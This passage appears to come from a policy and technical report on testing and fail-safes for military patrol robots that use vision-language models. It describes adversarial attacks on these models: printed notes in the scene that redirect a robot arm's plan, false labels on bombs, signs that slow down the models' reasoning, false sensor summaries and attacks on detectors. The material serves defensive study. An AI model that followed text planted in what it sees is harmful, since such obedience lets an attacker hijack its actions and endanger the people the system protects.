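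Recordings can't fully test a new model, because it may make the robot turn or stop at a different moment, and the old recording doesn't show what the camera would have seen from the robot's new position.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 version was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including failures caused by enemy cyber attacks. The current version, from January 2023, requires armed systems to work as intended, stay within a defined area, allow people to end their operation, and be "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation", according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

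That last requirement covers disguises, but "suitably" leaves open how many disguises testers must try and how many misses are acceptable. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless the weapon is exempt.

This review would not cover many patrol robots. A robot whose operator approves every shot probably isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition or Human Rights Watch's, and an unarmed robot isn't a weapon at all. The policy is aimed at wrongful engagements, so it may not cover a scout robot that overlooks a bomb, even though that mistake can kill soldiers. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even experts disagree about where the boundaries lie.

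In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The memorandum also calls for testing AI systems for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version presumably still applies.

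Congress might add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes detailed provisions in the Senate's draft defence bill and looser ones in the House version, but says their passage is uncertain. International rules may not require much testing either. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that in September 2026 the two countries got a UN draft to drop the requirements that autonomous weapons work "predictably" and "reliably".

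### Who is left to run the tests

Testing requirements do little good without people to check the results. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The test office's budget was cut by almost 80 per cent, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

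Hegseth said that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts could save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). CBS News reported that the office was evaluating more than 230 weapons systems at the time. If the workload stayed the same, the cuts would leave nearly eight systems for each civilian post, up from fewer than two.

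A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

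In February 2026, the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid the testing that the law requires. The cuts could also limit SABER's impact, because DARPA expects the test office to be one of the organisations that take over the programme's methods.

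A second GAO report, from October 2026, looked at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, an army wouldn't notice that a new disguise had started to work. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

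Cummings wants governments to invest in physical test ranges. She cites evidence from self-driving crashes and argues that no AI system that learns from data has become ready for use through simulation alone. A simulator contains only the situations its programmers thought of, while deception works by creating a situation they didn't anticipate. She suggests that governments share the cost with companies and that the UN, NATO and interested countries agree on specific test protocols. She also points to commercial aviation, where sharing accident reports helped solve problems that automation caused in the 1990s.

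Simulation remains useful for ranking thousands of possible disguises and choosing which to try outdoors. Outdoor trials then test the ranking, which is sometimes wrong, as Woo and Lee found with their ground patterns.

Some existing ranges could host such trials. In October 2026, DARPA sent four self-driving vehicles across a range at Fort Knox in Kentucky to find simulated enemy targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, and that a person approved the simulated fire. It mentions no attempt to deceive the vehicles. More exercises were due in December, and adding a few disguised targets to exercises like these would cost far less than building a new range.

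### When an army can't wait

One objection is that an army at war can't spend months testing. In the meantime, soldiers without robots check roads themselves, and some of them die. Hegseth takes this view of military AI in general. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army has orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous reconnaissance and breaching systems, with a target of fiscal year 2028.

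A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September 2026 shows how this thinking changes approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that officials can grant interim approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The armed services may not repeat a safety review unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This rule sensibly avoids duplicate paperwork, but a similar one for patrol robots would have to treat every retrained model as a material change.

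The argument against delaying deployment is strongest for an unarmed robot that adds a check where there was none. Even if it finds only 40 per cent of disguised bombs, it makes soldiers safer as long as they stay as careful as before. If they drive faster because the robot has gone ahead, they could be worse off. The argument is weakest for an armed robot among civilians, who are harmed by its mistakes and gain little from its early arrival. Gallego adds that an enemy could deliberately trigger such mistakes in hastily fielded systems, hoping that the host country will then restrict American bases.

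Supporters of early use can also reply that combat is a test. Ukraine's ground robots complete more missions in a month than the 12,000 trials in the plan. UNN reports that British companies will use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drones. Combat also reveals disguises that no tester had imagined, such as zebra stripes on trucks.

Unlike in a trial, nobody on a mission knows how many bombs the robot passed, so mission records can overstate its detection rate. Suppose a robot passes 100 bombs and detects 40. Of the 60 it misses, 10 explode or are found later, and nobody connects the other 50 with the robot. The records then show 40 detections out of 50 known bombs, or 80 per cent, twice the true rate. Data from more missions of the same kind won't correct this error.

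An army could learn what its patrol robots miss by having deminers recheck a random selection of the stretches that the robots marked as clear. Because real bombs are rare, it would also have to hide dummy bombs along the routes of live patrols. Both measures take up soldiers' time, but they let the army collect evidence about missed threats from ordinary patrols.

An army can run a shorter test before completing all 12,000 trials. Five trials for each of the 40 combinations make 200, which one robot can complete in just over four working days, a short delay even in wartime. Five trials have a 99 per cent chance of revealing a disguise that works 60 per cent of the time in a given light, and a 67 per cent chance of revealing one that works 20 per cent of the time. A robot that passes could start work as an extra check on roads that soldiers still treat as dangerous, while the longer trials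 continue behind the front.

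## Fail-safes and what each one costs

Even a robot that passes its tests will sometimes misidentify an object. A fail-safe is a design feature that limits harm when this happens, such as a rule that stops the robot when the evidence is weak. Every fail-safe has a drawback, and an enemy who works out what triggers it can trigger it on purpose.

### Covering the words

The most direct protection against a false label is to find any text in the image and cover it before the model identifies the object. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this on three vision-language models that plan a robot arm's movements. Each model received a photograph of fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets on a table, and an order such as "put the banana in the blue basket". The table also held a printed note intended to redirect the plan. The results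 table shows how often the note succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. The instruction was less reliable. With one wording of the order, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time. The model's written explanation mentioned the note in 99.9 per cent of the successful attacks, so a program could search explanations for such mentions and raise an alarm. It would also flag many notes the model had mentioned but rejected.

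No arm moved in these trials, and the notes contained commands rather than false names. Hufe and colleagues tested a similar defence against false names on five CLIP-type models, using a text finder to locate any text in an image and then blurring it heavily. Accuracy on images with added false words rose from 47–62 per cent to 69–81 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The text finder has to run on every image, which takes time on a small onboard computer, while the defences inside the model only need to be set up once.

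The larger drawback, as with Dyslexify, is that the robot can no longer read useful signs. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, reduces this problem by scoring each piece of text for risk and blurring only the risky pieces. This approach is better suited to blocking written commands than misleading labels. The words "soccer ball" give no order and look harmless, so a filter of this kind might well leave them visible.

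An enemy can also try lettering that the text finder misses. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested images with embedded commands on three newer models, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks worked 47, 47 and 85 per cent of the time respectively, and no single simple defence brought the rate close to zero on all three. In one defence, another model extracted the text and deleted suspicious parts, but the main model still received the original image, so these results are not evidence against covering the words. The attackers hadn't adapted their images to the defences, so a determined enemy might do better.

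### Comparing answers with and without the words

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces the text in an image instead of removing it. It finds words that could affect the model's answer and makes two copies of the image, each with a different irrelevant word in their place. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, that answer replaces the original one; otherwise, the original answer is kept.

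Across four models, this method corrected 67.9 to 75.0 per cent of the errors that false text had caused, and made 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of the right answers wrong. On questions that require reading, one model kept about 80 per cent of its normal score. It kept about 40 per cent with only one edited copy, because there was then no way to tell that the answer depended on the replaced words.

In a separate test, Lu and colleagues changed only the look of the false text, for example with a mild blur or a new font, and average accuracy rose from 57.1 to 64.6 per cent. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 86.6 per cent, close to the 88.9 per cent for images without false text. A blur therefore has to make the words unreadable, as it did in Hufe and colleagues' test.

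Keeping the original answer when the copies disagree makes sense for a general-purpose assistant, but it is the wrong choice for a robot looking for bombs. The original answer may be the one that the label produced. A safer rule is that a label may raise suspicion but never lower it:

p = max(p_visible, p_covered)

Here p_visible is the estimated probability of danger with the words visible, and p_covered is the estimate with the words covered. In the earlier CLIP example, the label cut the probability of "bomb" to 1.8 per cent. If covering the words brings it back to 90 per cent, the robot uses that figure and raises an alarm.

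The rule reduces missed threats but causes more false alarms. If someone writes "bomb" on a rock, the estimated chance that it is a bomb might be 80 per cent with the word visible and 1 per cent with it covered, and the robot stops for the rock. A very large label on a real bomb causes a different problem, because covering the label also hides most of the bomb. Both estimates could then be low, so the robot should treat a mostly covered object as unidentified.

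When deciding whether to fire, the robot should estimate how likely it is that someone is a lawful target, both with and without any visible words, and use the lower estimate. Words can then weaken the case for shooting but never strengthen it. A surrender sign can make the robot hold fire, but the word "rifle" on a bag can't make it request permission to fire. An enemy could exploit this with a fake surrender sign, although that could be perfidy.

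### Refusing to name the object

Covering words doesn't help with an object the model has never learned. In that case the robot needs to abstain, meaning it does not name the object and instead passes the case to a person or switches to a safe default. One common method scores how unfamiliar each image is and abstains when the score is above a cut-off.

A typical cut-off, like the one in *TriScore* (2026), flags 5 per cent of familiar images. On a patrol that passes 2,000 familiar objects a day, it would cause 100 needless stops a day, five times as many as the 20 false alarms in the earlier example. A cut-off that flagged fewer familiar objects would cause fewer stops but miss more unfamiliar objects.

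An enemy can attack the unfamiliarity score as well. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes attacks that make small changes to an image. These changes can make an unfamiliar image look familiar, which leads to a missed threat, or make a familiar image look unfamiliar, which causes a needless stop. The paper's defence adds random noise to many copies of the image and scores each copy. The scores of unfamiliar images vary more between copies, so the program uses that variation along with the median score.

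Under attack, this method scored up to 40 points higher than earlier ones on a 0-to-100 scale, but those tests used very small images. It also has to run the model many times for each image. Scott-Hayward (2022) had similarly pointed out in *Securing AI-based Security Systems* that an AI system that watches a computer network for attacks can itself be attacked.

The labelled bomb may resemble the model's training images, where paper, writing and round objects are all common. The label can make the model more confident instead of less.

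### A list of names with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction is a more formal kind of abstention. The software gives a set of possible names for an object, and under one assumption the set contains the right name at a rate the user chooses.

Suppose an army wants 95 per cent. It takes 999 labelled images that the model hasn't trained on and records the score the model gives to the correct name in each. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the 50th as the cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every name that scores at least as high as the cut-off. In symbols, for an allowed error rate α,

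P(the right name is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score for its correct name is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 50 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 50, so the set leaves out the correct name 5 per cent of the time. This is true however good the model is, but a poor model produces longer sets.

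A robot can stop whenever the set contains a dangerous name, and call a person when the set contains several names or none. Suppose the set includes every name that scores at least 10 per cent. In the CLIP example, the unlabelled bomb scored 99.3 per cent for "bomb", so its set is just "bomb". The labelled bomb scored 98.2 per cent for "ball" and 1.8 per cent for "bomb", so its set is just "ball". Because that set contains only one harmless name, the robot drives on, even though the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

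The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new image could have appeared anywhere among the 999 without changing the odds. It fails when an enemy breaks that assumption by preparing an object to get a low score for its real name. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) shows that even changes too small for people to notice can push the true rate far below the stated one.

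This method restores a guarantee for changes to an image up to a fixed size. It runs the model once per image, where earlier methods needed around 100 runs, so it could suit a small computer. But a sheet of white paper on a dark bomb changes many pixels by a large amount, probably well beyond any limit that keeps the sets short enough to be useful.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, set the cut-off using images they had attacked. This kept the rate close to its target for a range of attack strengths. According to their theory, attacking these images more strongly raises that range without widening it, so an army would have to guess in advance how strong the enemy's attacks will be. In their experiments, no pixel changed by more than about 9 per cent of the full brightness scale.

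Even when no enemy is trying to fool the robot, the 95 per cent is an average over all objects, so it can hide missed bombs, just as overall accuracy can. The army should therefore choose the cut-off for "bomb" using only images of bombs, including disguised ones.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

A second sensor can help by measuring something the disguise may not change. A thermal camera measures heat, and radar measures reflected radio waves. A metal detector isn't affected by paper, but scrap metal sets it off and it can miss a mostly plastic mine. A chemical detector tests for traces of the explosive, but it usually has to get very close, and residue from earlier fighting can cause false alarms.

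The detailed field results for camera and thermal images come from Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká's *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025). They flew a drone over 21 kinds of inert mine on the ground in Kansas in January and May, at different times of day, then blended the thermal images into the ordinary ones in 10 per cent steps and trained detectors on the blends.

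The best detector scored 86.8 on the 0-to-100 accuracy scale. The best settings were a flight height of 5 to 10 metres and a thermal share of 10 to 30 per cent. Accuracy was 61.9 per cent for anti-tank mines but only 19.2 per cent for anti-personnel mines, which are much smaller and pose the greatest threat to soldiers on foot. All the mines lay undisguised on the surface, where they stand out most from the soil in a thermal image.

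Gallagher and colleagues blended the two pictures before detection and used a single detector. This can improve accuracy, but it provides no independent check if a disguise fools that detector. With two separate detectors, the robot can treat conflicting results as a warning.

How much a second detector helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same threats. If each misses a share m of threats and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

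m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 5 per cent and no correlation, this is 0.25 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or 2.6 per cent, about ten times as high. The table gives results for the two possible rules, assuming that each sensor alone raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless objects.

| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
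|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Alarm if either detects a threat | 0.25% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Alarm only if both do | 9.75% | 7.4% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

A robot looking for bombs should raise an alarm if either sensor detects a threat, although this nearly doubles the false alarms when the sensors' errors are independent, from 20 a day to about 40 on the example patrol. An armed robot should require both sensors to agree before it asks a person for permission to fire.

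Disguises can make the average correlation misleading. If a label fools the camera every time but doesn't affect the second sensor, the robot misses 5 per cent of labelled bombs instead of all of them. If one pattern fools both, as *CDUPatch* showed is possible with ordinary and infrared cameras, the second sensor adds almost no protection. An army needs to measure how often both sensors miss the same disguised object. Public data for this is scarce. *MineInsight* (2025), a collection of multi-sensor recordings for demining robots, describes landmine datasets of any kind as relatively rare.

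The software also has to compare readings from different sensors. *RIPA* (2026) describes robots controlled by a language model that receives a summary of the laser scanner's readings. The researchers supplied false summaries, including one with close obstacles in seven of eight directions, and the attack worked every time. The controllers apparently didn't check the summary against other sensors or earlier readings. A separate program could run these checks, for example by rejecting a wall that appears within a fraction of a second.

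### Limits on what the robot can do

The next group of fail-safes is for cases where the earlier ones have failed to catch a misidentification. For an armed robot, the basic rule is that a machine identification alone never justifies firing, so a person must confirm the target from other evidence.

A software error can defeat a rule that exists only in software. A physical lock is safer because it keeps the firing circuit open until a person closes it, so the weapon can't fire even when the robot's confidence score is 100 per cent. The first four measures in the table mainly reduce wrongful attacks, and the log helps people find the causes of both wrongful attacks and missed bombs.

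| Measure | What triggers it | What it does | Cost | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical weapon lock | Nobody has released it | Prevents firing | Slower response | Attack before anyone can release it |
| Area and time limits | The robot leaves the area or the time runs out | Disarms the weapon | Gaps in protection | Send false position signals, or wait |
| Lost-link rule | No valid message for a set time | Disarms the weapon and stops the robot | Missions end early | Jam the radio |
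| Recall | A commander's order | Disarms the robot and brings it back | Lost time when the order is mistaken | Block or forge the order |
| Log | Every alarm, map entry and request to fire | Saves the evidence | Storage and radio capacity | Destroy or capture the robot |

If a robot stops shooting only when it receives a recall order, an enemy can jam the order. The army can instead design the weapon to stay armed only while it keeps receiving fresh, authenticated permission, perhaps every five seconds. An enemy can then use jamming to disarm a guard robot, but not to keep a malfunctioning one shooting.

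An area limit fails if the robot's position reading is wrong. On a robot parked at a fixed post, a metal stop can keep the gun from turning towards a village without relying on satellite signals. On a moving robot, the same stop would block a different direction each time the robot turned.

A useful log keeps the same records as a field trial, plus what the operator saw, the software version and the source of each map entry. Iranmanesh and Liu point out that their household robot didn't record sources, so names that came from stickers couldn't be told apart from names that came from objects. Sending copies back during the mission preserves the evidence if the robot is lost, and encryption prevents an enemy who captures the log from learning which disguises worked.

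### The safe response depends on the job

Stopping and doing nothing isn't always safe when a robot can't identify something. A route-clearing robot should treat the unknown object as dangerous and keep people away from it, while an armed guard robot should treat an unknown person as protected and hold fire.

| Situation | Route-clearing robot | Armed guard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown object or person | Stop, warn the soldiers and keep them back | Hold fire and call a person |
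| Sensors disagree | Assume there is a threat | Assume there is no lawful target |
| Lost radio link | Mark the rest of the road as unchecked | Disarm, but keep recording |
| No answer in time | Stay stopped | Hold fire |
| Main cost | Delay | The robot, or whatever it guards |

One robot may both look for bombs and attack targets, so its software needs to estimate separately whether people should keep away from an object and whether it is a lawful target. Suspicion about a parked car is a good reason to stop a convoy, but not to shoot the car's driver.

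Holding fire is easiest to defend when only the robot is at risk. If it guards a building where soldiers sleep, waiting can get people killed. The army can reduce that risk with barriers, lights and an alarm that wakes human guards, which give people more time to decide. If the position is safe only when a robot fires at people it can't identify, the army needs human guards there.

### When the enemy wants the robot to stop

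A robot that stops whenever it is unsure gives the enemy an easy way to delay it. One method works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a longer text takes longer to produce. In a July 2026 study, *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen used signs that led models to reason at length about problems that weren't in the scene.

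In tests on 3,000 road scenes, each of four texts slowed all three models, by an average factor of between 1.15 and 6.96. Random text made almost no difference. In an office, a printed sign about 1.9 metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle made the three models take 4.74, 2.06 and 2.03 times as long as they did without it. The attackers needed no access to the models' internal workings.

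In one road scene, the time to answer rose from 8.2 seconds with random text to 47.7 seconds with effective text. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel about 48 metres before getting the answer, instead of 8, so even a correct answer could come after the robot had passed the bomb.

Han and colleagues suggest limiting time and output length, monitoring to detect unusually long reasoning early, and providing a safe fallback, though they didn't test these measures. The fallback could be a smaller model that gives only a decision, but on a patrol this could help the enemy, because a smaller model may be easier to fool with a label. A better fallback for a route-clearing robot is to stop and report the road as unchecked. An emergency stop for obstacles should run separately from the model, so that it never has to wait for the model's output.

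Decoys can delay the robot without affecting its reasoning speed. If each closer look takes three minutes, the 20 daily false alarms in the earlier example take an hour. Another 100 suspicious-looking boxes would add five hours. An enemy with access to the model might cause similar delays by manipulating the images it receives. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the model's set of possible names for an object as large as it can, which would force a cautious robot to abstain repeatedly.

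Raising the alarm threshold in response to decoys makes the robot miss real bombs, though the army will be tempted to do it. The army could instead limit how much road the robot has to check in a day, send the convoy another way or clear the decoys. If the patrol runs out of time, the remaining road stays marked as unchecked on the map, so the enemy delays the soldiers but doesn't trick them into trusting the road.

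### The mislabelled bomb meets every safeguard

Suppose an unarmed robot with a model that can read is checking a road ahead of soldiers, and someone has written "soccer ball" on a roadside bomb. With the words visible, the model estimates a 1.8 per cent chance of a bomb, below the 5 per cent alarm threshold. When the robot covers the words, the estimate rises to 90 per cent and the alarm sounds. The robot stops, the soldiers stay back, and the map shows a possible bomb.

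In another case, the label is muddy and the text finder misses it, but the model can still read it. The robot then depends on its other safeguards. The table uses invented figures to follow 100 such labelled bombs through all of them. The last column shows needless stops on a patrol that passes 2,000 objects a day, assuming no two safeguards stop for the same object.

| Safeguard | Share caught of the bombs that reach it | Bombs still missed | Needless stops a day |
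|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, with and without the words | 72% | 28 | 25 |
| Check for unfamiliar objects | 30% | 19.6 | 100 |
| Second sensor | 60% | 7.8 | 20 |
| Comparison with yesterday's map | 50% | 3.9 | 40 |
| Operator watching all the video | 60% | 1.6 | 5 |

With all its checks running, the robot misses about 1.6 bombs in 100. It also makes 190 needless stops a day, which take nine and a half hours at three minutes each. Removing the check for unfamiliar objects would reduce these to 90 stops and four and a half hours, but the robot would then miss about 2.2 bombs in 100. An army with limited time might reasonably drop that check on this road, although it could be the only one that catches a new disguise.

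The figure of 1.6 is also optimistic, because it assumes each safeguard does as well on the bombs that earlier ones missed as on any others. A bomb under mud and leaves may be hard for the camera, the second sensor and the operator to detect. If every safeguard after the first catches only half its listed share, almost nine bombs in 100 get through.

For those bombs, the last protection is the wording of the map entry. Soldiers who read "clear" are likely to drive on. An entry such as "camera and radar found nothing, one pass at six metres, object with writing on it" gives them a reason to look again. If they don't, investigators can use the log to trace the mistake.
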